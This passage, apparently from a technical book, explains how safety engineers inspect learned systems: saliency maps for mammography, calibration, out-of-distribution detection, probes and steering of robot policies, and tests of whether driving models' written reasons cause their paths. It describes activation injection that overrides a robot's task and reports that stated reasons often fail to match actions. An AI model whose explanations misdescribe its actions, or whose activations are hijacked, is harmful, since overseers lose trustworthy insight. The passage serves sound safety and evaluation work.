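*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined three mammography classifiers on 1,345 X-ray views containing cancers. In dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 millimetres of the cancer 44% of the time, against 58% in other breasts. Much of the gap arose because dense breasts more often contained calcifications, tiny specks that the maps located less well than solid lumps. After adjustment for such differences, the peaks still located about 8 fewer cancers per 100 in dense breasts, but this difference was not statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

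In at least 94% of views, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the cancer score more than removing the least highlighted ones. Jaheen also replaced the tumour with surrounding tissue and found that the classifiers relied on the tumour less in dense breasts. Some of the maps that missed the tumour may therefore have accurately shown that the classifier was relying on other parts of the image. An inspector needs a map that reflects the classifier, even if a radiologist who wants reassurance would prefer one that lands on the tumour. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no reliable gain from larger networks, so better models will not necessarily produce maps that do both.

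*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested a vision-language driving model by cropping its camera images and adding noise, or by swapping in a contradictory scene, and concluded that its planning was "effectively visually inert". Software could still draw a colourful saliency map for such a model. Most programs rescale each map so that its strongest pixel is bright, which hides how little any pixel matters.

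### Confidence and calibration

Classifiers usually attach a confidence to each answer by converting their raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted mean gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts N detections into bins by confidence and calculates

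ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b. If 100 detections have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, the gap is |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1. If these are the only detections, the ECE is 0.1 as well. If there are also 300 detections at 0.6, of which 180 are right, that bin has no gap and the ECE falls to 0.025, although the overconfident detections are as overconfident as before.

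Averaging within a bin can hide a larger calibration error for one class. Suppose that of 100 detections with 0.9 confidence, 80 are labelled cars, all correctly, and 20 are labelled pedestrians, only 10 of them correctly. Overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, so the bin's gap is zero even though half the pedestrian detections are wrong. A detector's ECE also leaves out every object it missed, because missed objects have no confidence score. Inspectors therefore need calibration figures for each class and a separate count of misses.

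Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) popularised temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T chosen on held-out data. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.88. In one of the paper's image classifiers, the method reduced the ECE from about 17% to about 1%. It does not change the ranking of the answers, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. Jaheen used the method on the mammography classifiers, which separated malignant from benign views less well in dense breasts. A single temperature may not suit both patients with dense breasts and those without.

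### Inputs unlike anything in training

A classifier's measured calibration applies to the kind of data it was measured on. A classifier trained to recognize only cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide its confidence among those three even when the camera shows a loose horse, because it has no "none of these" option. It may well favor one class heavily. In training, a network learns boundaries between its classes, and its confidence tends to grow with distance from a boundary. If it has learned to classify tall, narrow shapes as pedestrians, an object taller and narrower than any person can get a higher pedestrian score than a real person.

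Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that, for a common family of networks, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number drives the confidence in some class towards 100%. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the proof does not describe ordinary camera images, but it does show that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs become more unusual.

Engineers therefore add a separate score for unfamiliarity. It may measure low confidence, the distance between an image's activations and those of the training images, or the disagreement among several networks trained from different random starting points. They set a threshold for the score, often one that accepts 95% of familiar images. In an early test with small photographs, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted at this setting from 34.7% to 4.3%.

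That test was fairly easy, and results are worse when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods by the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a familiar one, where guessing would score 50%. For a large photo classifier, the simplest method, which uses only low confidence, scored about 85% on clearly different images and about 76% on similar ones. On a road, the similar ones are often the dangerous ones, because a person in an unusual costume is more likely to appear than an image from another domain.

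False alarms are also a problem. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects one in twenty, so a camera taking ten frames a second would raise an alarm every two seconds on an ordinary street. Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

Medical software can receive unfamiliar inputs when a hospital changes its equipment. Jaheen's classifiers, for example, were trained on digitised film and have not been tested on modern digital mammograms. The data also contained only lesions that a radiologist had found, so the study cannot show how the classifiers would respond to a cancer completely hidden by dense tissue.

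A correct warning helps only if the next component handles it sensibly. In Tempe, the label "other" was in effect a correct warning, but the prediction software responded to it by treating the woman as stationary.

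## Reading and changing the internal representations of robot policies

Many vision-language-action models have no object list for an inspector to check. If a robot told to put a can of soup in a basket drops it beside the basket, the model's activations are the main evidence of what went wrong inside it. Researchers now read these activations with tools first developed for language models. They also change the activations while the robot is working to see how its behavior changes.

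Most of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as image patches or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. It has a stack of layers, each of which updates the lists and passes them to the next. Researchers call these evolving lists the residual stream. The robot model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has two such stacks. The vision-language stack processes the images and the instruction, while a smaller "action expert" with 18 layers plans a short sequence of movements, with one token for each.

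As with a planner's readable outputs, finding information in a network does not show that the policy uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the information and see whether the robot behaves differently.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small separate model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

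ŷ = w·h + b,

a weighted sum plus a constant. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a policy represents the distance from the gripper to a cup. She runs the robot many times and saves h and the true distance at every step. She then chooses the weights w and the constant b that fit some of the runs best, and tests the probe on the others. If it predicts the distance well, the layer contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The policy itself may never extract it.

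*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a clear case of this gap. The study tested five vision-language-action models, and one model without language for comparison, in more than 420,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task), nearly all in simulation. Probes on the late layers identified the kind of instruction a model had received, such as normal, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it still did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with a success rate of 86.7% under the normal instruction.

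An empty instruction still lowered π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8% on a set of tasks that share one scene, where the images alone do not reveal the goal. The rate fell less, from 91.0% to 31.6%, on tasks where the scene gives more of a hint. So the model used its instruction to help choose a goal but did not act on the "not", although a probe could detect it.

Researchers can also delete the direction that a probe found. They replace h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length one, so that the probe's output no longer depends on h. Grant and colleagues did this with probes that predicted the robot's movements almost perfectly, and the robot then failed at its tasks, which suggests that the policy relied on those directions. The evidence is stronger if deleting an arbitrary direction does no harm, since any deletion might damage the network enough to make it fail.

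### Reading value vectors as words

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took a more open-ended approach that needs no extra training data. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ.

Here x is the input to the block, aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers called that neuron's value vector. The input determines only how much of each value vector the block adds to the residual stream.

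The last step of a language model converts the residual stream into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so a researcher can feed it into this last step and list the words that score highest. In π0, an earlier model in π0.5's family, one vector in layer 15 gave "tough", "strength", "toughness" and "strong". Another, in layer 18, gave Spanish first names. Häon and colleagues counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 entries had something in common. Some vectors had no pattern, and in others the entries were alike only in spelling.

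π0 began as an ordinary vision-language model, and its robot training rewarded only correct movements. Even so, its value vectors had meaningful word patterns about as often as those of the original model. This shows that concepts such as "slow" survive in the weights, but not that they affect how the robot moves.

To test that, Häon and colleagues picked a set S of value vectors with related top words and held their activations at a constant:

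aᵢ(x) = α for every i in S.

Changing a model's activations to influence its behaviour is called steering. Researchers steered OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, by changing the activations of selected neurons while all others worked as usual. They tested this in simulation on ten long tasks, such as putting several objects away. On average, the robot arm's hand moved 27.73% further when they activated "fast" vectors than when they activated "slow" ones.

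This figure compares two interventions with each other, not with the unmodified robot. The results also varied a lot between settings. The largest difference was 148.54%, but reported effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the effect was tiny and in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Häon and colleagues tested steering on a real arm with π0-FAST, a variant of π0. They first trained it on recordings of the arm carrying toys at different heights and speeds, which were not labeled by height or speed. They then activated six vectors at a time. The "low" set produced the lowest paths and the "slow" set the smallest movements, but the "high" and "fast" sets gave results similar to no steering, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast by default. Six random vectors also made little difference, which suggests that the meaning of the vectors matters.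 Adding these words to the instruction had less effect than steering.

In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the computer calculated the commands that each steered version would have issued from the same images. The test therefore measured commands rather than a complete run by a slowed-down arm. In a complete run, a steered arm would reach different positions and the policy would receive different images, so errors could compound and change the result.

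Operators cannot rely on a "slow" vector to limit a robot's speed. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models or tasks. Their "slow" set for the arm included vectors whose top words were about safety, and their "fast" set included some whose top words were about risk.

### Sparse autoencoders

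Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, with overlaps. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. In the version that Grant and colleagues used, it computes

z = TopK(W(h − b)) and ĥ = Wᵀz + b.

The matrix W turns the activations h into a list four or eight times as long. TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The second step rebuilds an approximation ĥ from those 64 numbers, and training adjusts W and b to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. Because so few entries can be active at once, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for something recognisable, such as an open drawer.

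Autoencoders learn the features, and researchers name them afterwards, usually by looking at the scenes in which each is most active, so every name is a guess that needs testing. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and identified 79 concepts, including "put", "open" and "bowl". They then switched off individual features while the robot worked. Depending on the model, this had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. They think several features often carry the same concept, so others can fill in for the missing one. Switching off a feature would also have no effect if the robot did not use the concept.

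Before relying on any of this, an inspector needs to know whether the autoencoder has kept the information the robot needs. The usual check is R², the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Grant and colleagues showed that R² can be misleading by replacing π0.5's real activations with the reconstruction and measuring how often the robot still succeeded. One autoencoder averaged the activations over the 50 movements that the action expert plans at a time, then wrote the same reconstruction back to all 50. Its R² was above 0.95, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With an autoencoder that treated each movement separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

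Averaging removes the differences between the 50 movements, which the robot uses to distinguish approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. These differences may be a small part of the total variation, and R² does not measure how much the robot depends on each part. If the tester compares the reconstruction with averaged activations, R² leaves out the information lost by averaging entirely.

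Averaging is not always harmful. In X-VLA, another of the models, the success rate was 80.4% with the averaging autoencoder and 50.6% with the other kind. The way researchers write the result back also matters. In small tests on three models, the damage from averaging largely disappeared when Grant and colleagues added only their intended edit to the original activations instead of replacing them. They did not try this on π0.5.

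The original OpenVLA was even more sensitive to reconstruction errors. It chooses each part of a movement from 256 numbered steps, so a slight error can make it choose the wrong one. Using reconstructions from autoencoders with an R² between 0.87 and 0.96 reduced its success rate to zero at every layer except the last. The only reliable check is to put the reconstruction into the policy and test whether the robot can still do its task.

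### Copying activations from one task to another

Activation injection does not require anyone to find or name a concept. A researcher records all the activations at certain layers while the robot successfully carries out task A. The robot then starts task B, with a different scene and instruction, and at every time step t the researcher overwrites its activations with the recorded ones:

Hᴮ(ℓ, t) ← Hᴬ(ℓ, t) for each chosen layer ℓ.

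The rest of the network runs normally. Suppose task A was to pick up a can of soup. If the copied activations encode "pick up the soup", the arm should reach for the soup in the new scene. If they encode "move to this point and close the gripper", it should go to where the soup was in task A.

Grant and colleagues recorded activations in the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during task A, then overwrote the same layers with them while the robot attempted task B. The arm followed the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. The researchers call the copied activations a coordinate-bound motor program, meaning that they reproduce the recorded path through the same positions in the workspace, regardless of where the objects now are.

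The 99.6% is an override rate, which they calculate by comparing directions of movement. At each step they take

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B),

where the first term is the similarity between the robot's movement under injection and its movement in task A, and the second is the similarity to its normal movement in task B. A cosine of 1 means that two movements have the same direction. If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.40, Δ is 0.50 and the step counts for task A. If they are 0.62 and 0.60, the difference is too small to mean much. Grant and colleagues treat any difference of 0.05 or less, in either direction, as a tie and leave it out.

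Leaving out ties is reasonable, since two tasks may require similar movements at first, but it can make the effect look more general than it is. In X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, so its override rate of 99.8% applies only to the other 40%. Grant and colleagues therefore also report rates that include ties.

| Model | Episodes | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Success at task B |
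|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% (from hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (from hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the rates with ties come from somewhat fewer episodes and from the velocity of the robot's hand instead of its commanded movements, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. GR00T's result depends heavily on the choice of measure. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines 78.6% for injection into its action expert with 25.6% for injection into its vision-language part, which mostly left the arm stalled. In all five models, injection stopped the robot from doing task B, but it reliably produced task A instead in only some of them.

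The result for π0.5 is not very surprising, because once someone has overwritten the final layer, almost nothing about the current scene can influence the movement. The output still depends on the random noise from which the model generates a movement, and when Grant and colleagues copied that noise as well, the output matched task A's exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the last layers hold something close to a finished movement, and no longer a goal that the robot could pursue in a new scene. It does not show that π0.5 normally ignores where objects are.

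Random activations of the same size as the recorded ones gave an override rate of 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so disruption alone does not produce task A. When Grant and colleagues blended the recorded activations with the live ones, a quarter-strength mixture produced task A in 4 of 35 episodes and a half-strength mixture in 34 of 35. Shuffling the order of the recorded steps only lowered the override rate from 100% to 87%. The word "program" may therefore be too strong, since it suggests a fixed sequence and much of the effect remains without one.

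They repeated the experiment on a real arm, using a π0.5 model they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected a block-stacking task while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm performed the injected task in 18 of 26 runs and failed in the other eight because it had trouble gripping the toy. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

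Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed and released at the recorded position, picking up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closing on nothing. When they gave the same policy the ordinary instruction without injection, it reached for the object in its new place, so the errors came from the injected activations.

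Tests without any injection give better evidence of a weakness in the normal policy. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects from their usual places, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one task, it failed in all 25 starting configurations in one consecutive block but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring blocks. A policy that ties its movements too closely to familiar positions would fail in this way, but a policy with faulty vision might too.

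Another of their experiments located the representation of the goal. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 attempts. Adding a single direction to an early layer of the vision-language part raised this to 113, whereas adding a random direction of the same size gave 6. This is good evidence that the model uses the first direction, because adding it restored a specific behaviour. Similar edits worked in three of the other four models, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

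### Steering with successes and failures

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, used probes to make a robot more reliable. For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs of π0.5 and saved the activations of its action expert. They labelled every step of a successful run as a success. In a failed run, they labelled the steps as failures from the moment the hand left the region that the successful runs had passed through. They then trained small classifiers, one for each combination of layer and movement token:

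P(failure) = σ(w·r + b),

where r is the list of activations and σ converts the sum into a probability. On runs held back from training, the classifiers gave a failing step a higher score than a successful one about 88% of the time. (Other systems use similar classifiers to warn of failure instead of correcting it.)

In each layer, Lei and colleagues selected the token with the most accurate classifier. While the robot worked, they changed that token's activations to

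r′ = r + sα(‖r‖/‖w‖)w.

The number α sets the size of the push, between 3% and 20% of the size of r, and s is either +1 or −1. On 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or layouts, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, and 12 of the tasks improved. On a real arm, the success rate on two delicate jobs, removing a memory module and unplugging a USB connector, rose from 18% to 38% over 100 attempts. A push in a random direction left the simulated average at 44.0%, so disturbing the network alone did not produce the gain.

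Lei and colleagues set the sign s to +1 rather than −1 in six of the 15 simulated tasks and both real ones, even though this pushes the activations along w, towards the side that the classifier associates with failure. In one of these tasks, picking out a can of soup, the success rate rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. They suggest that w may represent a quantity that a task can have too much or too little of. They chose the sign by trial and error, because the classifier can predict failures without indicating how to prevent them.

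Steering directions also do not transfer reliably. One that worked when the robot confused soup with butter reduced the success rate in a variant where it confused soup with salad dressing. Each new task requires its own failures to learn from and dozens of trial runs to choose the steering strength. This effort may be acceptable for a factory job that a robot repeats thousands of times, but steering is less useful for a care robot that works in a different kitchen in every home.

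### Driving planners and surgical robots

Probes, autoencoders and injection work on any network whose activations are accessible, including networks that drive cars. Reading value vectors as words requires a language model, which many driving planners lack.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that uses a single front camera. Groups of features indicated whether the car was due to go straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives the intended route as an input, so this accuracy is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds. The route and the car's recent motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features.

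They then tested whether the features also responded to the road. They edited photographs, for example turning a green light red, and recorded which features changed. In a separate test, they increased each feature directly and measured the effect on braking. If a feature that responds to red lights also causes braking, the two results should agree. The results agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. A feature that responded to a red light was therefore only slightly more likely than chance to cause braking. Some individual examples were striking, such as a planned path that changed from driving on to stopping when the light turned red. However, the tests compared only planned paths, and no car carried out a changed plan.

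Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied autoencoders to two planners that score many possible paths and choose the best. They measured how active each feature was and how much it contributed to the score of the chosen path. Ranking the features by activity gave a considerably different order from ranking them by contribution. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight. An inspector who looked only at activity could have concluded that the markings helped produce the decision.

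Two of Motzkus and Bernhard's findings would matter to anyone certifying such a car. In one planner, removing the rear camera did not change the features at all, so the planner was apparently not using a sensor listed in its specification. In the other planner, features for "car ahead" influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. A car stopped ahead often means a red light, but a planner that relies on this would be least dependable at a red light with no car ahead. They also report that suppressing features linked to errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights, without retraining.

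The same mathematics would apply to a surgical robot with a learned policy, but the experiments would be harder to run. Lei and colleagues needed failed runs, and Grant and colleagues deliberately made their robots do the wrong task. Nobody can do either on a patient, so the work would have to take place in simulation or on artificial tissue, and its results might not carry over to surgery. An autoencoder that Grant and colleagues tested reproduced X-VLA's activations with an R² of 0.99 in one simulated environment but only 0.34 in another. Movement tied to fixed coordinates would also be more dangerous in surgery than on a tabletop, because organs shift with every breath. In the arm experiments, a displacement of about a centimetre was enough to make an injected grasp fail.

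### What a safety engineer can do now

The most useful test for coordinate-bound movement is to move the objects a few centimetres, leave the instruction unchanged and count the failures. This requires no access to activations. Testing consecutive starting layouts instead of a scattered sample can also expose a cluster of failures that an average would hide. Grant and colleagues recommend running such tests before deploying these models.

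An engineer with access to activations can start to narrow down a fault. Grant and colleagues offer two rules for models with a separate action expert. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert. If it hesitates or never commits to a movement, the fault is more likely in the vision-language part. The researchers derived these rules from faults they created themselves, so an engineer should use them to decide where to look first, then confirm the diagnosis by changing the suspected part.

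Removing one input at a time, as Motzkus and Bernhard did with the rear camera, is an easy way to find out whether a policy uses a sensor. Engineers should compare the effect of any change with that of a random change of the same size, and judge both by what the robot does over a whole task. They should test the reasons that some models write for their own decisions in the same way.

Steering is harder to justify as a safety measure. If an arm must never exceed a certain speed, a limit in the motor controller enforces that directly, whereas activating "slow" vectors only makes slower movement more likely. Steering also changes the policy that passed the original tests, so the engineer has to test it again. Grant and colleagues point out that someone with access to a robot's activations could redirect the arm without retraining the model, so a manufacturer that ships a steering interface has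 to control who can use it.

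## Whether stated reasons explain the action

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, and developers often present this text as an explanation of what the car does. In 2026 several research groups tested this by rewriting the text and recording whether the planned path changed. The results differ greatly between models, and reasoning that matches a model's driving well may have very little effect on the path.

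### From a sentence to a path

Alpamayo-1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters from the chip maker NVIDIA, writes one sentence that gives a manoeuvre and a reason for it, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. It then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The sentence can influence the path only if the model's design lets information pass from one to the other. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests four models that differ in this respect.

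AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence of tokens. Each path token stands for a short movement, and the model generates every token from all the tokens before it, including the text of its reasoning.

Like π0.5, Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, have a language part and a separate action expert. The action expert builds the path in several steps, each using the camera images and the numbers the language part computed while writing its sentence.

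ORION generates written answers about what the scene is like, which objects matter and what the car should do. It then condenses the images and the text into a list of numbers. A planner generates the path from this list, without receiving the text itself.

In some designs, the stated reasons cannot affect the action, however sensible they are. Manalu and colleagues excluded one such model, OmniDrive, because its planner does not receive the reasoning. In the four models they tested, the text can affect the path but does not have to, because information from the images can also reach the path without passing through the text.

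### Useful, accurate and causal text

Suppose a robotaxi generates text saying it will slow down for a cyclist, and then slows down. The text may have improved the driving, it may describe the action correctly, and it may have caused the action. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs a separate test.

Researchers test whether text improves driving by comparing a model's performance with and without it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call text that passes this test functional. On 200 scenes, they also compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. The later version often produced better paths even where an annotator judged its reasoning unchanged or worse, so better driving is not evidence of better reasoning.

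Good answers about a scene are not evidence of good driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if those things changed. The models' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the error in their paths, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Researchers can check whether the text describes the action correctly by comparing the two, but the text and action may match only because both follow from the same images. To find out whether the action depends on the text, researchers have to change the text and see whether the action changes, as with object lists and activations.

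The earlier paper *More Than Meets the Eye?* compared models trained with and without written reasoning, and proposed that the reasoning is a plausible by-product of planning and does not cause it. Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether one finished model acts on what it has written.

### Rewriting the model's reasons

Manalu and colleagues let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version and generated the path again from the same images, recent motion and random seed. They used five edits:

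- deleting the text
- replacing it with filler, such as a row of full stops of the same length
- swapping in a decision from another scene
- negating the decision with a fixed template
- having a language model rewrite the decision into a different one, for example by turning "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" into its mirror image.

A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase the original text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

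Δ = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path).

Here D is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two paths. ADE usually compares a planned path with a human driver's, but here both paths come from the same model. If a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 metres on average and an edit moves it by 0.8 metres, Δ is 0.6 metres. The researchers attribute this difference to the change in meaning.

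Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres, which gives a scale for judging the effect of changing its stated decision. Reversing that decision moved the path 0.639 metres more than paraphrasing it did, a difference equal to 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

The table gives Δ in metres for every edit, and the last column shows the full effect of blanking the cameras. The researchers used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, which are both collections of recorded drives.

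| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Negated | Reversed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
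| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. On average, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had 15.7% of the effect of blanking the cameras, whereas changing its meaning had 3.3%. Reversing the decision stated in ORION's text moved its path no further than paraphrasing the text did. Missing text may have had more effect because the models always had text in that position during training, which would make a blank a more unusual input than a wrong sentence.

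Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence had almost exactly the same effect as paraphrasing it, but each of the three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. The sentence may repeat what the action expert already gets from the images, which would explain why deleting it has little effect while contradicting the images shifts the path. If so, the text can influence the action, but in ordinary driving the car would do much the same without it.

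The 19.5% is not the text's share of the decision, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change that leaves the model without a view of the road. A car that fully obeyed "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" might end up only two or three metres from its original path, and its average distance from that path would be smaller because both paths start at the same point. By comparison, 0.639 metres is a considerable response, and the extra movement at the last point of the path was 2.09 metres.

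A weak response can also be a sign of good driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, sets two conditions for tests of this kind. The edited reasoning must still be plausible, and researchers should look for a change in behaviour, such as whether the car yields, rather than a particular set of points along its path. A sentence that directs the car towards a stopped truck arguably fails the first condition, and most passengers would want the car to ignore it. The ADE is also poorly suited to the second, because it measures how far the path moved but not whether it moved in the direction the new text called for.

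### Whether the car goes the way the model wrote

In a separate test, Manalu and colleagues left the model's text unchanged. They selected scenes in which the model had written that it would move left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM (93%) and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

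AutoVLA thus describes its direction well, although its path depends little on the meaning of its text. On DriveLM, reversing the stated decision had 8% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and swapping or negating it had less than 1%. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path have common causes. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as well as images, and if the instruction is to turn left, it can write "left" and steer left without the word affecting the steering. An inspector who only compared its sentences with its paths would trust the sentences far too much.

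The low scores of the Alpamayo models are harder to interpret because roads curve. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left to avoid a trash bin. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. But the lane curved to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line straight ahead of the car, and a test based on the endpoint would count this as a failure.

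Such cases are not rare. Yu and colleagues had language models judge whether paths matched their texts, using 74 pairs that people had judged consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 15 of them when it received only the points of the path, and four when it also received the car's position in the lane.

Road curvature probably distorts the Alpamayo results more than AutoVLA's. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended a median of 7.06 metres apart, which suggests real turns at junctions, and a gentle bend would not change which side those paths end on. The Alpamayo models often describe nudges of about a metre, and a bend can easily shift the path by more than that within six seconds.

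However, bends to the left and right should roughly cancel out, so if Alpamayo-1.5 reliably nudged in the direction it had written, its "left" paths should still end somewhat further left than its "right" paths. The medians were only 0.01 metres apart, but with 155 scenes and bends that shift paths by several metres, chance could hide a difference of a metre. Measuring the same paths from the centre of the lane would show whether the model nudged in the direction it had written.

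Alpamayo-1.5 did better when people judged the match. Yu and colleagues collected 150 of its texts and set aside 50 that misdescribed the scene, called for something unsafe or made no sense. Human annotators found that 74 of the remaining 100 matched the car's planned path. This figure covers manoeuvres of every kind, including keeping the lane and slowing down, so it does not replace the 46%. It does suggest that "no better than a coin" is too harsh a verdict on the model's texts as a whole, although a third of them had already been excluded as unreliable.

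### Removing the stated cause

If a model writes that it is steering around a truck, a natural way to test that reason is to remove the truck from the images. Manalu and colleagues used an image-editing program to erase the object the model had named, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera view that showed it. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. Each model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new path.

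The new texts consistently left out the missing object, which is good evidence that the models take the objects they name from the images. The planned paths did not always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path hardly changed. Road curvature cannot explain this, because the road was the same both times. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

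Disturbing the images as a whole gives weaker evidence. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applied eight kinds of sensor disturbance to Alpamayo-R1 and found that the kinds that changed the text more often also moved the path further, with a correlation of 0.99 across the eight kinds. Both outputs depend on the same damaged images, so they would tend to change together even if the text had no effect on the path. The path still moved by 4.13 metres on average when the text stayed the same, so unchanged text does not guarantee an unchanged path.

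### Driving under someone else's reasons

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in a driving simulator, where the car could carry out its altered plans. As a control, they first replaced each model's text with an identical copy and confirmed that the path stayed the same.

ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched its action in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement was lower, falling to 13% in one setting. This was partly because the Alpamayo models tended to brake early and then keep generating text about braking when the car was already moving very slowly.

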